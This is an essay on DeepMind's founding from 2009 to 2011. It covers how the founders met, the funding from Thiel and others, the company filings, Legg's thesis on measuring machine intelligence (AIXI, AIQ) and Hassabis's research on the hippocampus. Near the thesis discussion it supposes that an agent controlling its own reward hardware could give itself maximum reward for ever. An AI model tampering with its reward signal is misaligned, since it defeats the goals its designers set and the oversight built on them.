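# The Gatsby Unit and the origins of DeepMind, 2009 to 2011

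## How the founders met and how DeepMind was started and funded

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in November 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met shortly before as researchers at University College London (UCL). Google bought the company in January 2014. It is now called Google DeepMind and is one of the few leading laboratories in the field.

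The founders meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, a machine whose general intelligence far exceeds that of any human. Much of the company's early work used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

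In 2010, building AGI was an eccentric reason to start a company. Machines could not yet reliably tell a cat from a dog (Software Engineering Daily, *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby*, 2026). The aim no longer sounds eccentric in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company thinks AGI is close and has set up an institute to work out what should come next. What the founders wrote and did at the time is worth revisiting because they formed their ideas about how to build AGI, how soon it would arrive and what might go wrong before they had a product or a reputation to defend.

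### The Gatsby Unit

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit is a small research department at UCL that uses the same mathematics to study the brain and machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher who later shared a Nobel Prize in physics, set it up in 1998 and ran it for its first three years. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, through which David Sainsbury of the supermarket family gives to science and other causes, funded the unit.

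Peter Dayan, who supervised Legg there, took over as director in 2002. Dayan's best-known work joins the two halves of the unit's subject. Wolfram Schultz had recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when a drop of juice arrived without warning. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired in response to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then did not come, their firing dipped when it was due.

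In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that an existing algorithm behaves this way. Temporal difference learning is a form of reinforcement learning that uses each prediction of reward to correct the one before it. The correction is positive when things turn out better than predicted, zero when they go as predicted, and negative when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Computer scientists had developed the method for machines, and the monkey midbrain was doing something very similar. This was among the best precedents for anyone hoping to get from neuroscience to AI, and Legg had gone to work with Dayan.

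### Three routes to the company

The fullest early account of Hassabis's career is Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of whom he did not name. Hassabis declined to take part.

Hassabis was born in north London in 1976. He took up chess at four and by 13 ranked second in the world for his age. He finished school two years early, in 1992, and went to work for the game studio Bullfrog, where he wrote *Theme Park*, an amusement park simulation that sold 15 million copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he started his own studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its big project was a political simulation, *Republic: The Revolution*, which came out late and cut down, to lukewarm reviews. Hassabis closed the studio in April 2005 and began a neuroscience doctorate on memory and imagination at UCL the same year.

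Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis had planned his seemingly indirect path all along. By Matthews's account, Hassabis already thought at 20 that certain things had to be in place before he could enter AI at the level he wanted. Matthews believes that Elixir existed to give Hassabis practice at management, which seems a generous reading of a studio that spent years on a game it could not finish. Hassabis did learn from the failure, according to *Book Review*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter Millicosm on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Years of scripting game characters by hand had persuaded him that tidy rules would never lead to powerful AI, and he turned to the brain instead.

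Legg, a New Zealander born in 1973, had a background in software. Around 2000 he worked in New York for Webmind, a startup where the researcher Ben Goertzel hoped to create a thinking machine. He later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. He then took a doctorate under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. His 2008 thesis proposed a mathematical measure of machine intelligence. He went from IDSIA to the Gatsby Unit.

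Suleyman was neither a programmer nor a scientist. He had left Oxford without a degree to help set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and then joined a consultancy that brought opposing parties together over social problems. He knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother, a close friend. Hodson writes that Hassabis, while still at school, told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its social problems. Suleyman was born in 1984 and would have been about eight when Hassabis left school, so the story is doubtful as told, and it was more likely Suleyman who was still at school.

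### The meeting, and the choice of a company

According to all the published accounts, Hassabis and Legg met at UCL, and Legg said in later interviews that they met at the Gatsby Unit. They must have met after Legg finished in Lugano in 2008 and before the summer of 2010, when they were looking for funding.

Hodson gives Legg half a sentence, as an "AGI-obsessed New Zealander" who joined Hassabis's company. Millicosm's *Book Review* gives him a much larger role, though it says Hassabis would have preferred David Silver, a friend from Cambridge who had worn himself out programming *Republic* and still felt burned by Elixir. Legg held stranger opinions about AI than Hassabis did, and he knew people Hassabis didn't, including Hutter, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The money came through these contacts, so Hodson seems to understate Legg's role.

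Hassabis and Legg already had places at a good university, but they started a company partly because AGI was hardly a respectable academic subject. Legg has since recalled that a researcher who talked about it in those years could expect colleagues to think him eccentric at best. Hassabis had also run a business for seven years and knew how to hire and raise money.

Hassabis also wanted a particular kind of workplace, which Hodson describes as a hybrid with the drive of a startup and the brains of the greatest universities, though that passage concerns the terms he sought from Google in 2013. Another review of Mallaby's biography, *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby on a picture that Hassabis returned to from time to time, of a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, all working on safe superintelligence. A chief executive can order everyone to work on one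 problem, an authority that a professor does not have over colleagues. All of this is later testimony, and people tend to remember their reasons as neater than they were.

### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

DeepMind's funding came through a conference in San Francisco, the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the summit every year. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000, at first to build a superintelligent machine himself, but within a few years he had come to think such a machine would be dangerous unless its makers took great care. The "singularity" is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that their intelligence explodes. Hodson lists talks from the 2010 programme, including "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". The investor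 Peter Thiel, who had made his first fortune at PayPal, funded the event.

Hassabis gave a talk there in August 2010 titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Systems neuroscience is the study of how brain regions and circuits together produce functions such as memory and planning. The first slide had a blue swirl in the corner with the word DeepMind under it, and Hodson writes that nobody had shown the name in public before. In Hodson's telling, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel. Hassabis has since told interviewers that he knew Thiel had been a strong chess player, so he talked about chess instead of the company, and Thiel was interested enough to invite him back to make a proper pitch.

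Millicosm's *Book Review* gives a different account, in which Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

These versions are more compatible than they seem. Hassabis could well have tried for a year to get a speaking slot and eventually got one through a colleague who knew the organisers. Legg certainly had standing there, since he also gave a talk at the same Summit, on measuring intelligence. If Hodson's year is right, Hassabis was already seeking money from Thiel in the summer of 2009, more than a year before the company existed.

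Yudkowsky's role is harder to judge. Hodson's account of the approach to Thiel doesn't mention Yudkowsky, but Mallaby interviewed Hassabis and Hodson did not. However, the Millicosm essay condenses a book chapter into a few sentences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. This is some support, though Altman was not a party to the deal either. Yudkowsky probably made an introduction, but it is unknown whether Thiel would have invested without it.

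Thiel's own reasons for investing had little to do with the dangers of AI. Hodson reports that at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. LessWrong's *Book review*, citing Mallaby, adds that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre to have thought of AGI as too mainstream in 2012.

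### Incorporation and the first round

Published dates for the founding vary, but the British company register resolves most of the confusion. According to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, with a Cambridge address and a director called Tom Pickthorn. It appears to have been a shelf company, which a law firm sets up in advance and hands over to a client. On 15 November it changed its name to DeepMind Technologies, and Hodson gives that day as the official founding date. Filings of 8 December record Pickthorn's departure and the appointment of Hassabis as director and Suleyman as company secretary.

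The shell company was formed in September 2010 and took the name DeepMind on 15 November. Hassabis had put the logo on a slide in August, before the company existed. In October 2014, the *Who We Are* page on DeepMind's website included the words "Founded in 2011". Perhaps the founders were counting from when the money arrived.

Hodson says they raised £2m, of which Thiel contributed £1.4m. He does not say when, but we can make a reasonable guess by comparing the share issues in the register with the changes of director.

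| Shares issued | New directors in the filings of those months | Investor who fits |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2010 | Demis Hassabis (December) | probably the founders themselves |
| 25 February 2011 | David Gammon (March), Luke Nosek (April) | Thiel, through Founders Fund |
| 28 December 2011, 31 January and 24 February 2012 | Legg, Suleyman and Jaan Tallinn (January) | Tallinn's fund |
| 2 December 2013 | none | Tallinn's fund again |

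The dates in the first three rows come from Companies House's list of filings up to March 2012, and the last comes from its later entries. The matching to investors is inferred. In December 2010 the company also split its existing shares into smaller units, a usual step when founders divide a new firm among themselves. The company adopted new articles of association with the February share issue, and two outside directors joined soon afterwards, as expected when investors arrive. Nosek was a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that he and Thiel had helped to start. The investment that Hodson lists under "Thiel" is therefore most likely the same one that other lists give as "Founders Fund", and adding the two together would count it twice.

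Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that Legg became a director only on 23 December 2011, more than a year after the founding. It lists his occupation as "None".

### The backers who came later

DeepMind said on its 2014 website that it had support from "some of the most iconic technology entrepreneurs and investors of the past decade". Lists of these backers tend not to separate early investments from later ones.

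Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, replied to a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* to object to how it described his role. He wrote that he took no part in the first round, and that his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. This is consistent with the company register, which lists him as a director in January 2012, during the second set of share issues. His board seat probably mattered more than the fund's small stake. Tallinn was worried about AI risk before he invested, and he has since said that he holds stakes in AI companies to have a voice on safety inside them.

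Elon Musk invested later still, after first meeting Hassabis in 2012, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. In a June 2014 interview, Musk told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could turn out dangerous, and not to make a return. His stake was small, and its main effect may have been unintended. According to both reviews of Mallaby's book, he bragged about the investment to Larry Page of Google, which drew Google's attention to DeepMind.

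It is less clear whether Horizons Ventures took part in the founding round. The firm invests the personal fortune of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. MacroPolo's *Horizons Ventures* describes it as interested in disruptive technology and names DeepMind among its early investments. An online chronology, *Timeline of DeepMind*, dates money from both Horizons and Founders Fund to 1 February 2011. The register has no share issue on that day, and databases often show the first of a month when their compilers know only the month. The date is close enough for Founders Fund, but it is too little evidence to place Horizons in the founding round. Scott Banister, an entrepreneur from the PayPal circle, also appears on lists of DeepMind's investors, but without a firm date or a stated reason, so there is too little evidence to place him in that round either.

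Two backers have given the danger of AI as a reason for investing, but neither invested before the last days of 2011. Peter Thiel, whose investment made the founding possible, was worried that AGI would come too slowly. His Founders Fund still had the largest share when Google bought the company, with 4,490,487 of its 16,406,358 shares, or about 27 per cent, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Hassabis had 21 per cent, Suleyman a little over 5 and Legg 4.5.

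### Russell Square

Hodson writes that the company's first proper office was the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. The registered office was 33 Glengall Road, in south-east London, until June 2011, so the company may not have moved into the attic at once, although a registered office can be just a postal address.

The founders chose London deliberately. It kept them close to the university they were hiring from and out of sight of Google and Facebook, which were already competing for machine learning researchers in California. Many early recruits came from continental Europe. One of the very first was Daan Wierstra, who had been a doctoral student at IDSIA during Legg's years there. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led research at the Swiss institute, has since counted Legg and Wierstra among DeepMind's first four members. The company stayed small for some time.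 For the year to September 2011, it filed the short form of accounts that British law reserves for small companies. David Silver, whom Hassabis had wanted from the start, joined later, when the team was teaching neural networks to play Atari games and needed someone who knew more about reinforcement learning.

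## Shane Legg's thesis and its measure of machine intelligence

Legg admitted that the title of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), was deliberately provocative, since most researchers thought the subject belonged in science fiction. He wanted to show that scientists could study superintelligent machines with mathematics before anyone knew how to build one. Much of the thesis builds on the theory of his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, and on papers they wrote together. Most of it is about what intelligence is and how close a real program could come to a theoretical ideal, but a short final chapter is about whether building such machines is wise.

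### From many definitions to one

Legg collected dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. Most describe an individual who interacts with an environment and succeeds at something in it. Many also stress learning, which implies that the individual does not know the environment in advance. Legg condensed them into a working definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

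The definition leaves out reasoning, consciousness and every other particular faculty, because Legg cared only about what these let an agent do. It also leaves out efficiency. Legg argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

### Building the formula

Legg expressed this mathematically using the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns reward. Both playing chess and training a dog fit this framework.

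Legg writes π for the agent and μ for the environment. He requires the rewards in any one environment to add up to at most 1, so the agent's expected total reward, V(π, μ), is a score between 0 and 1.

The "wide range of environments" consists of every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so a plain average is impossible, and Legg gives more weight to simple ones. He follows Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet, because he wants the score to reward sensible guesses even when they turn out badly. In one of his examples, a man repeatedly offers a player a ten-dollar note, which the player gets by answering "yes". After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. Yes is still the intelligent answer in round 13, even if the man secretly plans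 to shoot anyone who gives it and a dim player survives by luck after saying no.

Legg also needed a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A program that prints 1s for ever takes one short line of code. Legg estimates that a program for the digits of pi would be at least ten times as long, so the digits of pi are more complex. A long string of random digits is more complex still, because the shortest program for it is little more than the string itself.

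Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. The full score, which Legg calls universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The Σ means that the products are added up over all computable environments.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple one and 0 in the complex one gets 0.9/8, or about 0.113. An agent that scores 0.1 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one gets 0.1/8 + 1/1024, or about 0.013. By this measure, the first agent is more than eight times as intelligent. Mastering the complex environment added less to the second agent's total than an extra 0.01 in the simple one would have.

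Under Legg's measure, an agent can't make up for failing at easy things by doing one hard thing very well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores lower than a trivial program that can only learn to continue 0000… or 1111…, because it could only play chess, and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. Legg accepted this result, though he conceded that it was counter-intuitive. He also thought that, by this measure, AI had gone backwards as researchers turned to increasingly narrow systems.

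### AIXI and the limits of real programs

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, a mathematical model called AIXI. In each round, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It then works through every possible sequence of future actions and responses, uses the weighted programs to judge how likely each response is, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

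AIXI's top score is no evidence that the measure is right, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents in which AIXI already came first, as they explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A theorem of Hutter's provides a better argument for AIXI. If any general agent can eventually learn to do as well as possible throughout some class of environments, so can a version of AIXI built for that class. In some environments, no agent can be sure of doing well. For example, an agent may have to guess between two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, with no way back.

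No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires knowing which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out in every case. The number of possible futures also grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Legg describes one simplified version that still needed impossibly large resources, and another that ran but could play only very simple games.

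In chapter 5, Legg asks whether a cleverer simplification might work. He studies the narrower task of predicting the next bit in a sequence, since an agent has to predict the results of its actions to choose well, and he allows the predictor unlimited time and data. For any predictor, making each bit the opposite of its prediction produces a sequence that it always gets wrong. The program for this sequence is barely longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor able to learn all sequences with a complexity of up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more.

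The chapter's other main result is that powerful predictors exist, but beyond some value of n nobody can prove that any particular program is one. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that certified a predictor for complexity n, and print that predictor. The search program would then be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. The argument is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Legg estimates that this limit applies when n is on the order of 1000 bits, about as much information as two lines of plain text.

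This was bad news for anyone hoping to derive a practical AGI from an elegant theory. Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the theorems are less discouraging than they may sound. They apply to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and Legg also proved that the sequences which need complex predictors take an enormous time to compute, so an engineer could ignore them. A complexity of a few thousand bits is also tiny compared with that of ordinary software. The theorems do rule out a short, general algorithm that comes with a proof that it can learn anything.

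Chapter 6 of Legg's thesis began as another attempt to scale down AIXI but produced a new rule for temporal difference learning, the method central to Dayan's work on dopamine. The rule sets its own learning rate, which programmers otherwise have to tune by hand. Legg tested it in experiments.

### Objections to the measure

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, known technically as the reference machine. A task that takes one line in one language may take a hundred in another, so the choice of language can affect which of two agents scores higher. Legg replied that the weights can change only by a bounded factor, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. He expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple. He also passed on Dayan's suggestion to let the agent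 keep what it learned from one test environment to the next so that it could adapt to the language's bias.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the problem is worse than this. They constructed a language that gives a great deal of weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent sticks to a fixed pattern of behaviour, but never rewards it again if it departs from that pattern. An AIXI based on this language will not risk a departure unless it expects almost no reward from carrying on, so it never finds out that departing would not end its rewards. If the fixed pattern is a bad one, this AIXI scores close to the minimum when an ordinary language sets the weights. With the right choice of language, any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum.

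Pure prediction does not have this problem, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed and can correct itself, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it tried. Dayan's remedy would therefore probably do little for an agent that never tries anything new. Leike and Hutter call their languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which is a large concession from Hutter, who invented AIXI.

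It is also impossible to compute the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) listed this as one of the measure's two major limitations. (Schmidhuber had been on Legg's dissertation committee.) Legg answered that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people check for as many as they can. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks instead, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good answer, provided that someone can turn the definition into a usable test.

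Other critics objected that the measure counts only reward, so a machine could in principle earn a high score by looking up answers in a gigantic table, without understanding anything. Legg called his approach "unabashedly functional" and did not mind how a machine succeeded. Another complaint was that such an agent cannot choose its own goals. Legg replied that people may not really choose theirs either, since their ambitions may serve drives that evolution gave them.

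Legg had more trouble explaining where the reward comes from. Events have no built-in reward, so something has to interpret them and assign one. If the agent controlled that process, it could give itself the maximum reward for ever, which Legg compared to taking the perfect drug. He avoided the problem by making reward part of the environment, outside the agent's control. That works in a definition, but a real machine's reward signal comes from hardware that the machine might be able to control.

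### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg presented a practical version of the measure in his talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit. According to Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post by an attendee, Legg said he had done much of the work in the previous week. The test ran AI programs in more than 1000 environments. A person who tried a few of them found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand. The blogger thought it the most interesting talk of the Summit, but wanted to know whether the environments favoured the program Legg was testing.

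That program was MC-AIXI, the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced the two parts of AIXI that make it impossible to run. MC-AIXI samples possible futures instead of working through them all, and it weighs a limited family of predictive models instead of every program. David Silver, Hassabis's friend from Cambridge, was a co-author. His address was University College London by July 2010, when Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) published *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter paper on the same agent.

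Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation by the time he and Joel Veness published the test, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they create environments by generating random programs in BF, a tiny language with eight instructions, plus one they added for randomness. The chance of drawing a given program halves with each extra bit of length, so simple environments turn up more often, roughly as Legg's formula requires, and nobody has to compute K. Each long program is rare, but there are so many that programs of 20 symbols or more still make up a significant share of the total.

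In each round the program reads the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discard programs that run for too long. They run each of the others twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. An agent's AIQ is its average result over the whole sample. They used 10,000 programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many.

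| Rank in runs of 100,000 rounds | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | learns a model of the environment and plans ahead |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | as Q(λ), but sets its own learning rate, as in Legg's thesis |
| 3 | Q(λ) | standard reinforcement learning that also gives credit to earlier actions |
| 4 | Q(0) | a simpler version that gives credit only to the latest action |
| 5 | Freq | usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far |
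| 6 | Random | acts at random |

All the learning agents scored lower in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because it learns slowly. Its score rose consistently when Legg and Veness increased the amount of planning it did.

Legg and Veness had expected this order and took it as a sign that the test works, but the evidence is weak, partly because one or other of them had helped create each of the top two programs. MC-AIXI also assumes that simpler explanations are more likely, which is true of these environments by design, so the blogger's question was a good one. Small changes to BF made little difference to the results, but Legg and Veness tried no other language and agreed that somebody should. All six agents were programs, so the ranking didn't measure how far the best of them was from a human.

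## The plan to learn from the brain, and the forecast for human-level AI

The brain is the only general intelligence known to work, and Hassabis and Legg both hoped to learn from it. Hassabis presented the plan at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Legg had described his version eight months earlier in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), which also forecast when human-level AI would arrive. They agreed on most points but disagreed about which field would solve the hardest part.

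### The Summit talk

According to Hodson, Hassabis began with two approaches that he thought were mistaken. Researchers in symbolic AI had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need. This was popular in the 1980s and 1990s but had not worked, and Hassabis thought the mind was too subtle to describe this way. Other researchers were trying to copy the brain's physical network into a computer. Hassabis compared the size of that job to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought they were studying the wrong level of the brain, like someone trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.

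He proposed to find out how the brain processes information and to write software that uses the same methods. Two days before the talk, he told Kurzweil Library in the interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that he was interested in the brain's algorithms, not in the neurons and chemicals that carry them out. A program might run the same algorithm differently, since silicon has different constraints from living tissue. He thought whole-brain emulation was at least 50 years away from producing AGI.

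Hassabis most wanted to find the algorithm the brain uses to get from perception to concepts, such as from seeing an image to knowing what a city is. Machine learning had no good way of doing this. He and his colleagues at UCL were trying to find out how the brain does it, using tools that ranged from brain scans to recordings of single cells. The forum post *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists the talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning". That title describes the plan better than the one Hodson gives, because Hassabis did not expect neuroscience to supply a complete design.

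One of his examples was sleep. He told the audience that recent studies showed the sleeping brain replays experiences and draws general principles from them, and that AI researchers should build systems that do the same. DeepMind's Atari-playing agents later stored their past experiences and kept learning from random samples of them. DeepMind (2017) cited replay as an example of how neuroscience can inspire new algorithms. This gives neuroscience a little too much credit, because the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay for machines in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

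### Imagining a beach

Hassabis had studied memory for his doctorate. Doctors had known for decades that people with damage to the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, lose their memory for events. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked whether such people can still imagine events that never happened.

They tested five men with this kind of amnesia and ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. An experimenter read out ten prompts, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and each man described each scene in as much detail as he could without using a real memory. Seven prompts were ordinary settings, such as a pub or a forest, and the other three were possible events in the man's own future, such as next Christmas.

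The patients' scenes averaged 27.5 on a richness scale from 0 to 60, compared with 45.1 for the healthy men's. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would appear in about two of every thousand experiments. The patients' scenes were also fragmented. After imagining each scene, the men chose statements that described it, such as "it was a collection of separate images". The resulting score for spatial coherence averaged 0.1 for the patients and 3.7 for the healthy men. One patient did no better when given relevant photographs, sounds and smells, so his difficulty was not simply a lack of details to work with. Hassabis and his colleagues suggested that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting that holds details together in both imagination and memory.

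The study was small, and the main scorer knew which men were patients. A second scorer, who did not know, rescored two of the fifteen men, with similar results. One patient imagined scenes as well as anyone. Hassabis and colleagues suspected that some of this patient's hippocampus still worked.

Later studies mostly support the finding. In *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients*, a new group of patients averaged 24.2 on the same scale, against 47.5 for healthy people. Other researchers have described patients who could still imagine scenes. Mullally and Maguire replied in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (2014) that one such group did not really have amnesia. Eleanor Maguire supervised Hassabis's doctorate and co-wrote the original study and both of these papers, so this defence is not independent. But *Imagination as a fundamental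 function of the hippocampus*, a later review by a different group, also reports that many patients with hippocampal damage have severe trouble imagining future or fictional events.

The finding was attractive to someone who wanted to build AGI, because it suggested that the same mechanism is used to remember the past and to imagine what might happen next. An agent has to imagine possible futures to plan ahead.

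### The Australian challenge

Hodson writes that in 2018 Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate, but he doesn't name the researchers or specify the findings. He almost certainly means Nolan, Vromen and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code*. They disputed a brain-scanning study from 2009 but did not dispute the work on amnesia.

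In that study, *Decoding Neuronal Ensembles in the Human Hippocampus* (Hassabis, Chu and colleagues, 2009), volunteers found their way to four spots in each of two virtual rooms. (Peter Molyneux, the game designer who had been Hassabis's boss at Bullfrog, was a co-author.) When a volunteer arrived, the view tilted down to the floor, which looked the same at every spot, while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner measured activity in tiny cubes of brain tissue. A program trained on some of the scans could then identify from activity in the hippocampus where the volunteer was standing. This was surprising because the neurons that respond to particular places seemed to be scattered at random. Each cube contains about 10,000 neurons, so every cube should have had much the same mixture.

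Nolan and colleagues suspected that landmarks seen on the way had affected the scans. They hid the landmarks and moved 18 volunteers along curving paths to one of two unmarked spots. The volunteers knew where they were 96 per cent of the time, but no version of the analysis could identify the spot from activity in the hippocampus. Hassabis's team had already argued in 2009 that landmarks could not explain their result, because their volunteers had taken different routes and seen the landmarks at different times. Nolan's team also used a different task, so their failure to find the signal does not prove Hassabis's team wrong.

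The statistical objection is harder to answer. To show that the hippocampus held more information about position than a neighbouring region, the 2009 team had used a test that assumes every measurement is independent. Their measurements were not independent, because they came from overlapping patches of brain. When Nolan and colleagues used the same test to compare a region with itself, about half of the comparisons were significant, whereas a sound test would have given about 5 per cent.

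No DeepMind program relied on reading a person's position from a scan, so the dispute is weaker evidence than Hodson suggests that the science behind DeepMind's work is far from settled. But Hassabis had told the Summit that fMRI was making it possible to study the brain's software, and each fMRI reading blurs together thousands of neurons over about six seconds, so it gives only coarse, indirect evidence of how that software works.

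### Legg's version

Legg wrote *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* after a year among neuroscientists at the Gatsby Unit. He thought that what they knew of the brain already resembled "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". They understood reinforcement learning best. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand how it worked in humans within ten years, they said they already had a good idea.

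Legg's main evidence was that the brain uses a form of temporal difference learning. The method corrects each prediction in proportion to an error:

error = reward received + new prediction of future reward − previous prediction

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first it predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The monkey then starts to predict some reward just before the juice, and over many trials the prediction moves earlier, until it begins at the light. By then the light, which still comes as a surprise, raises the prediction from 0 to 1 and produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These errors match the firing of Schultz's dopamine neurons.

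Legg admitted that the evidence pointed to three different versions of the algorithm at once, and he expected neuroscientists to sort this out within a year or so. He also noted that the brain seems to switch between planning with a model of the world and acting without one, and that it rewards itself for finding useful information. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He replied that the brain's use of it was a good hint, and that each such hint left fewer designs to search through. He made a similar argument in Oxford in March 2010, in a talk that the Oxford Martin School advertised as *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*

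The hard part was the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which does most of the processing that turns sights and sounds into concepts. Legg could not tell how much progress neuroscientists were making with it, and he doubted their work would help AGI much for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would instead produce a good enough substitute within ten years. His candidates included deep belief networks, which learn to represent data in layers of increasing abstraction. Hassabis was looking for the same ability in the brain.

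### The forecast and its critics

Legg wrote in a 2009 post that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, he traced the idea to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read around 2001. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, so finding algorithms that could use them would be valuable. He expected that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. The 2009 post includes the argument about computing power but not the one about data, so he may have made his reasoning neater in hindsight.

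In the post, Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and concluded that the main problem would be finding the right algorithms. He was nearly right about the hardware. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine at the end of 2020, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 on the standard test, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Legg mentioned that graphics cards could train deep belief networks about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. The graphics cards mattered more, because in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two of them to train the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom.

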